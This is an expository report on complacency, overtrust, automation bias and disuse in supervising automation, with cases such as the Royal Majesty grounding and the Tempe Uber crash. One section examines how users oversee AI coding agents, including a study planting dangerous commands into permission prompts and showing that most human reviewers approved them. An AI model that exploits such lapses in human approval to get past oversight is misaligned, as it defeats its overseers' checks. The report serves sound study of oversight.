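The best interval between checks is inversely proportional to the square root of the failure rate, so if failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval becomes ten times longer. An operator who responds by checking a tenth as often is right to do so.

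Suppose that at the pumping station, walking to the painted scale takes 0.01 units of the operator's time, and each hour with a stuck float causes a loss of 20 units. The float sticks once in 1,000 hours, which is about one ten-hour night in 100.

| | Float sticks once in 1,000 hours | Float sticks once in 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval between checks | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Average delay in noticing a stuck float | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
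| Total cost per 1,000 hours | 20 units | 2 units |

With the better float, the station costs a tenth as much to run, but each failure goes unnoticed ten times longer. An investigator who arrives after the one failure in 100,000 hours will find that the operator hadn't looked at the scale for most of the night. The operator was following the cheapest possible schedule, even though this looks like negligence.

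Moderate departures from the best checking interval also make little difference. Checking half or twice as often as the formula recommends raises the total loss 25% above the minimum, while checking a tenth as often raises it to about five times the minimum. To show that people check too rarely, a researcher therefore needs to find a large shortfall or have very good estimates of *c*, *λ* and *m*. Outside the laboratory, the failure rate alone may be uncertain by a factor of ten.

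The square root depends on damage building up steadily, but a stuck float does no harm for four hours, and then the tank overflows, which costs about 100 units more than a timely rescue. Checks just under four hours apart prevent every overflow, and checking more often gains nothing. When checks are more than four hours apart, the total cost per hour is 100*λ* + (*c* − 400*λ*)/*τ*. If *c* is less than 400*λ*, the operator should check every four hours. If it's more, the operator should never check. When a check costs 0.01 units, *c* equals 400*λ* if the float sticks about once in 4,000 nights. If it sticks less often, the lowest-cost policy is never to check, which most people would call complacent.

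This is a reason to be careful about the model as well as the word. Like the break-even test, the model counts only average cost, and it assumes that the operator knows the failure rate. Someone who has seen 500 nights without a failure can't tell whether the float sticks once in 1,000 nights or once in 10,000, and the right number of checks is different for each. Real operators don't check at fixed intervals either. People who watch a bank of dials tend to look at those moving quickly or close to a limit, which is sensible when the dials work but doesn't help them notice one that is stuck.

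Moray later called an operator who samples at the best rate *eutactic*, and one who samples more often *sceptical*. The terms never became common, but they reflect the fact that operators can check too often as well as too rarely. Checking too often wastes effort that other tasks need.

*A sampling model to ascertain automation-induced complacency in multi-task environments* applied this kind of reasoning to a flight simulation with one automated task. In that model, unlike in the formula above, the best checking strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability, so the optimum has to be calculated for each task and its costs. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model indicated that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others but improved over time. The paper treats this improvement as inconsistent with complacency, which should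 make monitoring worse as people get used to the automation. But it doesn't explain the inefficiency, and slow learning of a good strategy is only one possible reason.

### Is complacency a folk model?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) made a more basic criticism in *Human Factors and Folk Models*. They argued that complacency, like some other popular concepts in the field, is a folk model, a label that sounds like an explanation. In their view, such concepts replace one vague term with another, such as "overconfidence" or "self-satisfaction", instead of breaking it down into things a researcher can measure. They also argued that no evidence can prove these concepts wrong, and that people readily stretch them to cover situations far from the ones in which they arose.

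This circularity appears in accident reports. Saying that the crew of the *Royal Majesty* were complacent doesn't explain why they followed a false chart for more than a day if the only evidence of their complacency is that they followed it. The explanation can also do harm, because investigators who stop there won't find out why the navigation display looked normal.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied to this line of criticism in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*, citing many experiments to defend the three related concepts in the title. They argued that researchers can measure these concepts through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, and can separate them from the performance they are supposed to explain.

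Parasuraman and Manzey's definition of complacency separates how often a person checks from whether they miss a failure, so a claim that someone was complacent can be shown to be wrong. If an eye tracker shows that a person looked at the gauges as often as the standard required but still missed the failure, the person wasn't complacent, and something else, perhaps the display, must explain the miss.

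By that test, the 1993 experiment is incomplete. It showed that people with constant automation missed more failures, but it didn't compare their checks with an optimum, so it is only an inference that they checked too little. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) came closer to making that comparison. Its 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. They could open readings to verify each diagnosis, and the experimenters counted how many of the necessary readings they opened. Participants generally opened too few, and those who opened the fewest were more likely to accept a false diagnosis. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked more.

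Dekker and Hollnagel seem right to criticize complacency as a verdict after an accident, when nobody knows how often the operator looked or has said how often would have been enough. But they seem wrong that the concept can't be made testable. Even the 2008 experiment has a gap, because its standard was complete verification of every diagnosis. If checking takes time or effort and the aid is nearly always right, the best strategy may require less than that, which is Moray and Inagaki's objection again.

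### People supervising AI coding agents

The same dispute now arises for a new group of operators, the users of coding agents. These are AI systems that write software and run commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code is one of the most widely used. It originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. Working with automatic approval is a form of switched control, because the agent carries on until it stops or the user interrupts it.

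Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people's supervision changes with experience, based on usage from late 2025 and early 2026.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

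A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

Automatic approval and interruptions both rose, although the first suggests more complacency and the second suggests less. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is reasonable, but it means some of the extra interruptions may just replace refusals that users would otherwise have made at a prompt. The figures don't show whether experienced users correct the agent more often in total.

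Other explanations are possible. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings push new users towards approving each step. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. In many interruptions, the user isn't catching a mistake. When Anthropic had its own model classify the reasons, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Some users wanted to take the next step themselves.

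Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, which its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Anthropic was arguing for its own product, auto mode, which replaces most prompts with a classifier that blocks risky commands. The company made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026.

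A 97% approval rate can't show complacency by itself, because it depends on how many commands deserved approval. Let *q* be the fraction of commands that a careful person would refuse, *d* the share of those that users do refuse, and *a* the share of acceptable commands that they refuse anyway. Then

refusal rate = *q·d* + (1 − *q*)·*a*

The refusal rate alone doesn't show how well users catch bad commands. If 3% of commands are bad and users refuse all of those and no good ones, the refusal rate is 3%. If only one command in 1,000 is bad, users might catch just a seventh of the bad ones but also refuse 3% of the good ones because they changed their minds. Their refusal rate would also be about 3%, even though they are close to useless as a safeguard.

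Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work, which indicates that they do object to some things. But a plan involves many choices a user might disagree with, while most individual commands are routine, so even a careful user would reject a larger share of plans than of commands.

Measuring *d* requires commands known to be bad, so Anthropic planted some. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, which suggests most were recognisable as dangerous. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

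This is much better evidence than the approval rate, and the decline resembles the one that Parasuraman and colleagues found after 20 minutes of steady automation. It still isn't conclusive. Fifty harmless prompts in a row are a good reason to believe dangerous ones are rare, so even an optimal checker would show some decline. People who click quickly may also reach 50 prompts sooner, which would make the late group look worse than the early one even if nobody's attention had slipped.

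The testers also had little to lose from a destroyed file, because they weren't working on their own projects, although knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful than usual. At work the stakes can be far higher. Suppose that reading a prompt properly takes five seconds and that one command in 10,000 is dangerous. A user then spends about 14 hours reading for each dangerous command caught. That time is well worth spending if the command would delete a company's customer database, but not if it would delete a scratch file. Whether a user who approves without reading is complacent therefore depends on what the agent can reach.

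## Overtrust and reliance beyond what the automation can do

An operator may neglect the painted scale because they believe the automatic unit would notice a stuck float. This is *overtrust*, the belief that automation can do more than it can. *Overreliance* is leaving a task to automation in conditions it can't handle, whatever the operator believes. Complacency is monitoring too rarely, and *automation bias* is following an automated aid's advice, or waiting for its prompt, despite other evidence.

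At the pumping station, each of the four could occur without the others:

- **Overtrust.** The operator wrongly believes that the unit can detect a stuck float, but still checks the scale every hour, as the rules require, and takes over promptly when the float sticks.
- **Overreliance.** Firefighters are drawing water faster than the unit can replace it. The operator knows this and is watching the scale closely, but leaves the selector on AUTO because the manager has forbidden manual running.
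- **Complacency.** A second float takes over when the first one sticks. The operator knows how reliable both are, but looks at the fault light once a night instead of every hour, and reports a stuck float five hours late. The unit has held the level throughout.
- **Automation bias.** The operator is running the pump by hand with the help of a screen that gives advice, and knows that the advice is wrong one time in ten. The scale has just shown 4 metres. The screen recommends more water, and the operator turns up the dial out of habit.

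Overtrust and overreliance often occur together, since someone who overtrusts a machine has less reason to check it. But they need different remedies. Teaching operators about a machine's limits won't help those who already know the limits and rely on it too much anyway.

Automation bias can lead people to follow an automated aid's advice when they shouldn't, or to fail to act because the aid gave no warning. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether pilots would wrongly follow an aid in a flight simulator in the 1990s. Every pilot who received a false engine alert shut the engine down. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would not shut down an engine on such an alert alone, so people may not accurately report how much they rely on automation.

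### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour that depends on trust, but also on workload, the effort of switching the automation on, and operators' confidence in their own skill. People can therefore trust a machine without using it, or use one they distrust.

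*Calibration* is how closely a person's trust matches what the automation can do. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when the automation's capability changes. *Specificity* is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole machine over the long run.

Suppose an operator's trust is their estimate of the chance that the automatic unit will hold the water level all night. The unit's true success rate depends on the weather, and calm, stormy and frosty nights are equally common. Any operator running the pump by hand succeeds on 75% of nights, whatever the weather, and knows this. The operator should take over only on frosty nights, when the unit's success rate is below 75%.

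| | Calm | Storm | Frost | Average error | Takes over in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit's true success rate | 98% | 80% | 62% | | |
| Cautious operator's estimate | 88% | 70% | 52% | −10 points | Storm and frost |
| Trusting operator's estimate | 98% | 96% | 94% | +16 points | Never |
| Undiscriminating operator's estimate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | Never |

Although the cautious operator's calibration is poor, their resolution is perfect, because their trust and the unit's success rate both fall by 36 points between calm and frosty nights. Taking over needlessly on stormy nights lowers the success rate from 80% to 75%.

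The trusting operator's estimate falls by only 4 points, and the undiscriminating operator's doesn't fall at all. Both leave the unit in control on frosty nights, when it succeeds 62% of the time and they would succeed 75%. The undiscriminating operator's trust is exactly right on average, so a questionnaire about general trust in the unit would reveal overtrust only in the trusting operator.

Specificity can be functional or temporal. If the unit is excellent at adjusting the pump but can't detect a stuck float, an operator with high functional specificity would trust it with the first job but not the second. If frost sets in at 3 a.m., an operator with high temporal specificity would trust the unit less from then on, while one with low temporal specificity might do so only after weeks of poor performance at night.

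A general inclination to trust machines differs from overtrust. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected only 19%. They suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine's performance.

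### Overtrust in driver assistance

Trust can rest on what the automation has done so far, how it works, or what its designers meant it to do. Lee and See call these performance, process and purpose. Inagaki and Itoh, who study driver assistance, classify overtrust by which of them a driver overrates:

- **Performance:** the system has coped with everything so far, so the driver assumes it will cope with whatever comes next.
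- **Process:** the driver hasn't read the manual and assumes that it doesn't matter how the system works.
- **Purpose:** the driver can't explain what the system is doing but assumes that it must be necessary.

Their second dimension is how often the driver sees the system work. Adaptive cruise control operates on most journeys, so drivers can learn from experience what it does. The danger is a new situation that looks familiar but differs in an important way. Most drivers rarely or never see automatic emergency braking operate, so any trust they place in it depends largely on what others, such as car dealers, have told them.

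Inagaki and Itoh treat overreliance as a decision separate from overtrust, which depends on what the driver expects to gain and whether there is time to intervene. They use the term only when overtrust leads to the decision, a narrower usage than the one here. Relying on cruise control frees the driver's attention, and the driver can usually override it in time. Emergency braking acts for only a few seconds, too briefly for the driver to benefit from relying on it or to correct it.

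This reasoning influenced policy in Japan. Regulators had allowed emergency braking only to make collisions less severe, partly because they feared that drivers would stop paying attention if the system could prevent collisions. A government task force used Inagaki and Itoh's framework to argue that drivers would have little reason to rely on the system in this way, and approved developing it to avoid collisions altogether. The argument seems to overlook that a driver who expects the car to stop by itself can gain something on every journey, such as time to look at a phone. The framework can't be used to determine whether many drivers behave this way; that has to be measured.

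### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 and ran aground near Nantucket the next night with 1,509 people aboard. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the navigation error to a satellite antenna cable that worked loose about 52 minutes after departure. The satellite receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading, so the autopilot no longer corrected for wind and current. The ship was about 17 miles off course when it grounded more than 33 hours later.

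The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, then displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about 3 inches high. The officers knew what the letters meant but testified that they hadn't noticed them, even though they used the same receiver to plot the ship's position every hour. The much more prominent radar display still showed the ship on its planned route.

The bridge also had an alarm that should have caught the error. The autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded the alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, it used the same compass and speed readings as the autopilot. The two positions stayed close together as the error grew, so the alarm did not sound.

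Satellite reception had sometimes failed on earlier voyages. When this happened, the radar map jumped about and the alarm usually sounded. The NTSB infers that the crew probably took the absence of these signs to mean that the position was accurate. If so, they overrated the alarm, which could detect some failures but not this one.

The officers' conduct is better documented. The chief officer saw a radar target about when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and assumed it was that buoy without confirming it by sight. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts then reported red lights and, later, blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing.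 This is a clear case of automation bias because he received the contrary evidence without having to look for it.

Some of the causes lay with the cruise line and the equipment makers. The cruise line had set up the receiver to fall back on dead reckoning, but the autopilot's manufacturer said nobody had told it. The autopilot couldn't recognise the receiver's signal that the position data were invalid. The receiver could also trigger an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The second officer had three weeks of on-the-job training, but no exam or formal instruction on the integrated navigation system. The depth alarm was still at its harbour setting of 0 metres. At its usual setting of 3 metres, it might have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

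The autopilot's manual had warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and suggested automating the supervision too as the next step.

In its letter to the cruise line, the NTSB listed the watch officers' "overreliance" on the automation first among the probable causes. In this report's terms, that finding concerns what the officers did and would hold regardless of what they believed.

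### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a prototype self-driving Uber car travelling at about 40 mph struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was in the car because the automation might fail. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her movement, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path.

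| Time before impact | Automation | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects her, but predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Has not yet taken over |
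| 0.02 seconds | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The interface did not alert the operator until the last fifth of a second before impact. Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve hard for no reason. During the delay, the software checked the hazard or the operator could take over, but the operator received no alert to do so. The design also ruled out braking hard just to reduce the force of a collision that the car could no longer avoid within its braking limits.

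The operator had driven this route in autonomous mode 73 times. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. This is much stronger evidence of complacency than a missed failure alone, because she was supposed to watch the road and there is a measurement of how far she fell short.

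Her beliefs about the car are unknown. She may have thought it would stop for anyone in the road, known that it could fail and taken the risk, or not thought about it at all. Her own account doesn't settle the question. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet display just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction then.

Uber's arrangements made a lapse in attention more dangerous. The company had replaced two-person crews with a single operator. It prohibited phone use and had a camera facing the operator, but rarely checked the recordings. It had also set Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking to switch off in autonomous mode, partly because Volvo's and Uber's radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking avoided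 hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and measures against complacency as contributing factors. That seems a fair account of the last six seconds before the crash, but the NTSB could have given more weight to a design that depended on one person's unbroken attention and did almost nothing to maintain it.

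### Partial automation in ordinary cars

Both accidents involved paid operators. Private drivers face a similar task when they use *partial driving automation*, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the main regulator in the United States.

NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, concluding that drivers expected the system to do more than it could, and that its checks on driver engagement were too weak given how freely drivers could use it. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars to strengthen those checks, and NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the recall was adequate.

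NHTSA extended this scrutiny in 2025. In January, it upgraded its investigation of Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. Cars using the system had hit stationary vehicles on highways at night. In October, the agency opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) after reports of cars running red lights and entering lanes of oncoming traffic. It is examining, among other things, whether drivers get enough warning to intervene. Even an attentive driver may have little chance of correcting a car that suddenly turns the wrong way, so these Tesla cases may not involve overtrust. Opening an investigation is not a finding that the system is defective.

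### Why an accident record rarely proves overtrust

Vehicles and ships record positions, speeds and sometimes where the operator was looking, but they don't record beliefs. Investigators have to infer beliefs from conduct, and the same conduct can follow from very different beliefs. Suppose that 20% of test-car operators overtrust the car, and that 30% of those operators watch videos at work, compared with 20% of the others. If investigators find that an operator was watching a video, the probability that this person overtrusted the car rises only from 20% to about 27%. (These figures are invented, but the update will be small whenever boredom and habit explain the behaviour almost as well as overtrust does.)

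Testimony can only partly fill this gap. Operators speak after the accident, when they know what went wrong and may face blame for it. The Tempe operator's account conflicted with the data, and the second officer of the *Royal Majesty* gave his captain a false report before the ship ran aground. Even honest operators may misjudge themselves, as the pilots in the engine experiment did.

Overtrust also depends on what the automation could do, which investigators often know much better afterwards than anyone did at the time. The captain and chief officer of the *Royal Majesty* had served on the ship since 1992, and the captain said its satellite reception generally failed for only a few minutes at a time. Given that experience, their confidence may have been reasonable but still too high. Accidents are also a selected sample. Other crews may have trusted the same equipment just as much and arrived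 safely, without anyone investigating what they believed.

Experiments can separate these possibilities because the experimenter controls what people know and can see whether they are paying attention. In a 2018 test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues, 76 people supervised a highly reliable but imperfect self-driving car. At the end, the car failed to avoid an obstacle in its path, either a stationary car or a large bag. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it, so inattention can't explain those crashes. Most plausibly, the drivers expected the car to respond, which makes the crashes good evidence of overtrust without complacency.

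### What reduces overtrust

The same experiment shows a limit of *attention monitoring*, in which a system tracks the driver's eyes or hands and reminds the driver when either wanders. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but many still crashed. Explicit instructions about the car's limitations didn't prevent crashes either. Attention monitoring might well have helped in Tempe, where the operator was looking at something else, but it does little for a driver who watches a hazard approach and waits for the car to brake. After the Tempe crash, Uber introduced real-time monitoring and went back to two operators. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem, but it had no measurements of their effect.

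Another approach is to show operators how uncertain the automation is. Helldin and colleagues tested this with 59 drivers in a simulator, showing some of them a continuous display of how well the car could drive itself in snowy conditions. These drivers took over faster when they needed to, but also spent less time watching the road, which is reasonable if the display is accurate but dangerous if it is wrong. In the advice experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. Operators can also miss a display, as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* missed the warning on their screen. An indicator of uncertainty has to be noticeable, and the automation has to be able to detect its own uncertainty. The unit at the pumping station couldn't do this with a stuck float, because it has no sign that anything is wrong.

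Some evidence supports letting operators experience failures in training. In Bahner and colleagues' process-plant experiment, it led people to check the aid more. Studies of training against automation bias have had mixed results. In some, people became less likely to follow wrong advice but no better at noticing problems the aid had missed, while other training did help student pilots notice such problems.

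The kinds of failure used in training probably matter as well. Officers of the *Royal Majesty* had seen satellite reception fail before, but those failures were conspicuous, so the officers may have come to expect that any failure would be obvious. Training should therefore include failures that give no warning, such as a display that freezes at a plausible value.

A designer can also block the automation from engaging outside the conditions it was built for. This prevents some overreliance without having to change what the operator believes. At the pumping station, a thermometer could keep the selector off AUTO on frosty nights, which would raise the success rate on those nights from 62% to 75% for both the trusting and the undiscriminating operator. The benefit depends on how well the designer has identified the dangerous conditions and whether an operator is ready to take over.

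Uber's system already had a restriction of this kind, because it would drive itself only on roads the company had mapped. The Tempe crash happened on one of those roads, on a route the test fleet had driven about 50,000 times. The software had difficulty with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, a situation that a restriction based on location couldn't rule out. Such a restriction might even encourage overtrust, if drivers conclude that the car can handle anything on a road where the automation will engage.

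## Disuse and needless takeovers

Operators can also make the opposite mistake and not use a machine that would do the job better. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) defines disuse as failing to rely on an aid when a rational person would, because relying on it brings more gain or less loss. By this definition, leaving a machine unused is not disuse merely because its designer wanted people to use it. An operator at the pumping station is right to leave the selector on HAND on frosty nights, when operators hold the level better than the automatic unit.

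The comparison has to cover many similar occasions, because one good night on HAND doesn't show that the unit would have done worse. It also has to include the effort of switching the automation on and off, which can be large enough to reverse the result.

Disuse can waste an expensive investment. Lee and See mention paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers. But it is hard to tell whether operators in a working plant were wrong to reject a controller, because nobody knows how well it would have performed. For this reason, much of the evidence on disuse comes from simulations.

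### The pasteurisation plant

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray used a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice to study how people choose between manual and automatic control. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the first experiment. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could set each to manual or automatic. They completed 10 training and 50 experimental trials over three days, rating their trust after each one. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately, and trust fell sharply.

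Lee and Moray fitted an equation to these ratings, which Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reprint:

*T*<sub>t</sub> = 0.570 *T*<sub>t−1</sub> − 0.740 *F*<sub>t</sub> + 0.296 *F*<sub>t−1</sub> + 0.062 *P*<sub>t</sub> − 0.013 *P*<sub>t−1</sub>

*T* is trust on a scale from 1 to 10, and *P* is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. *F* is the size of the fault, coded from 1 (the pump is about 15% off its setting) to 4 (about 35%), with 0 for no fault. The subscript *t* marks the current trial, and *t* − 1 marks the previous one. Adding earlier trials did not improve the fit.

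The equation shows how trust recovers. The table gives the effect of the largest fault on trust, assuming the operator keeps performance constant.

| | Fault lasts one trial | Fault continues |
|---|---|---|
| Trial on which it starts | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| One trial later | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Two trials later | −0.3 | −3.8 |
| Eventually | 0 | −4.1 |

After a brief fault, most of the lost trust returns by the next trial, about six minutes later, and the rest returns over several more trials. The psychologist Bonnie Muir had expected trust to collapse after a failure and recover more slowly. In practice, a fault would probably lower performance too, which would deepen the loss of trust. A continuing fault reduces trust much more, although trust still levels off above the bottom of the scale.

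People adjust their trust in a machine according to their own results as well as its performance. Yang and colleagues had 75 people pick out pictures they had seen before, with advice from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants answered alone, saw the advice, gave a final answer, learned whether it was correct and rated their trust. Wrong advice lowered trust more than right advice raised it. Wrong advice also lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was wrong than when it was right, so part of the change in trust reflected the outcome. Right advice raised trust more when the participant's initial answer had been wrong.

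### Trust minus self-confidence

In their 1994 paper, Lee and Moray modelled the use of automation as depending on the gap between trust in the automation and confidence in one's own manual control. Raeth and Reising give the equation, which in simpler notation is

*U*<sub>t</sub> = *φU*<sub>t−1</sub> + *α*(*T*<sub>t</sub> − *S*<sub>t</sub>) + *βB* + *e*<sub>t</sub>

*U* is the share of the work the operator gives to the automation, *S* is self-confidence, *B* is the operator's general leaning towards or against automation, and *e* is random variation. The constants *φ*, *α* and *β* set the weight of each term.

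Operators can trust a machine and still not use it if they trust themselves more. An operator who rates the automatic unit at 80 out of 100 and themselves at 90 will tend to choose HAND. Telling this operator how good the unit is may achieve little if the problem is that they overrate their own skill with the dial.

The first term represents inertia. Suppose that *φ* is 0.8 (an invented figure) and that a fault permanently pushes trust below self-confidence. The operator makes only a fifth of the eventual change on the first trial and about half of it by the third.

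Lee (1992) reports in the doctoral thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* that this kind of model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much people used the three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results. These figures are high for a model of human choice, but they include the effect of each person's standing bias. Dzindolet and colleagues stress that participants differed widely in which mode they preferred and, once they had assigned a subsystem to a mode, rarely changed it during the session, even after a failure. If most people keep their initial mode, a model that includes their starting mode will fit well even when trust has little effect from one trial to the next.

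The clearest evidence of disuse comes from a related experiment, reported in Lee and Moray (1992), *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*. Operators switched to manual control, as they should, when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances made the plant hard to control by hand, very few switched to automatic. The rest continued manually, even when this led to a catastrophic failure.

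Engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than giving a manual command, so effort can't explain the difference. Lee and Moray conclude that operators were biased towards persisting with manual control. Such an operator might rescue the pumping station when the float sticks, then keep running the pump by hand long after somebody has repaired the float.

Distrust has one advantage. In the last of Lee's four thesis experiments, operators looked more often at automation they didn't trust. So a distrustful operator who leaves the automation running may supervise it better than a trusting one, though this takes some extra checking.

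### False alarms

False alarms can lead people to stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. This can happen even with a fairly accurate alarm if real failures are rare.

Suppose the second float considered earlier only sounds an alarm and leaves the operator to respond. It catches 90% of stuck floats and trips needlessly on 1% of good nights. If the main float sticks on 1% of nights, 10,000 nights will produce 90 real alarms and 99 false ones, so nearly half are real. If it sticks on 0.1% of nights, there will be 9 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about one in 12 is real, even though the alarm is just as accurate as before.

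Ignoring the alarm would still be a mistake. Switching to HAND for the night at every alarm would save 900 units by catching the 9 stuck floats and lose 200 to needless takeovers. Walking over to check the painted scale first would be even better, since the 109 walks would use up about one unit in total. By the definition based on results, silencing this alarm is disuse, even though eleven out of twelve alarms are false.

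People often don't reason this way. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. An operator at the station who did this would respond to about 8% of alarms and probably catch at most one of the nine stuck floats. Dzindolet and colleagues note that, in another study by Bliss's group, telling people how trustworthy an alarm was reduced the cry-wolf effect.

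The engineer Joachim Meyer separated two ways of depending on an alarm. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds. *Reliance*, in a narrower sense than usual, is carrying on as normal when it is silent. An operator with high compliance and low reliance checks the scale at every alarm, but also when the alarm is silent. An operator with low compliance and high reliance checks it in neither case, so the alarm in effect makes no difference.

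In *On the independence of compliance and reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested 32 students who tracked a target while monitoring a simulated aircraft system with an automated aid. An aid that missed failures seemed to reduce only reliance, but one prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and harmed overall performance more. If false alarms had reduced only compliance, as seems natural, a designer could choose which kind of dependence to protect. Perhaps false alarms are more conspicuous than misses, so people lose faith in the whole device.

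Designers often accept extra false alarms because a missed failure is so much worse. At the station, a miss costs 50 times as much as a needless takeover, but this justifies a very sensitive alarm only if the operator keeps responding to it. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, who found that the threshold at which an alarm performs best by itself is not the one at which the alarm and operator perform best together.

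### Choosing oneself over a better aid

Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues tested disuse in a task simpler than running a plant. Students saw about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, each for three-quarters of a second, and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. A computer program called a contrast detector also gave its own answer for each photograph.

In one version, students saw the program's verdict before giving their own. They were wrong 27% of the time when the program was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, regardless of whether the program's accuracy was 60%, 75% or 90%. Dzindolet and colleagues interpret this as more misuse than disuse. But a soldier who is hard for the program to find may also be hard for a person to find, so the students might have made some of the same errors without seeing the program's verdict.

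In the other version, students saw the program's answer only after giving their own. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the program's on ten random photographs, at 50 cents per correct answer. Of those told that the program had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% did so after learning that the aid had made half as many errors as they had.

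Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce's 2002 chapter on usage decisions gives two reasons why people who know they have a choice might choose the worse option. They may misjudge which option is better, or know which is better and choose the other one anyway. Accurate feedback can correct a misjudgement, but it won't help someone who already accepts that the machine is better.

The students' written reasons suggest that both causes contributed. Nearly a quarter of those in one experiment said they trusted the aid less than themselves. Others felt they should earn the reward by their own efforts, which one student wrote seemed "more 'fair'". Students gave this reason more often when the aid was another person's answers than when it was a program. In a further experiment, feedback after each photograph or at the end of the session reduced disuse, so at least some disuse came from misjudgement.

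An experiment with a cafeteria coupon at stake is a weak test of how people would use a dangerous machine. Dzindolet and colleagues predict that people put in more effort when the stakes are higher, which could make disuse a bigger problem than misuse in combat. They mention interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems. The prediction is untested, and frightened soldiers might instead welcome the help of automation.

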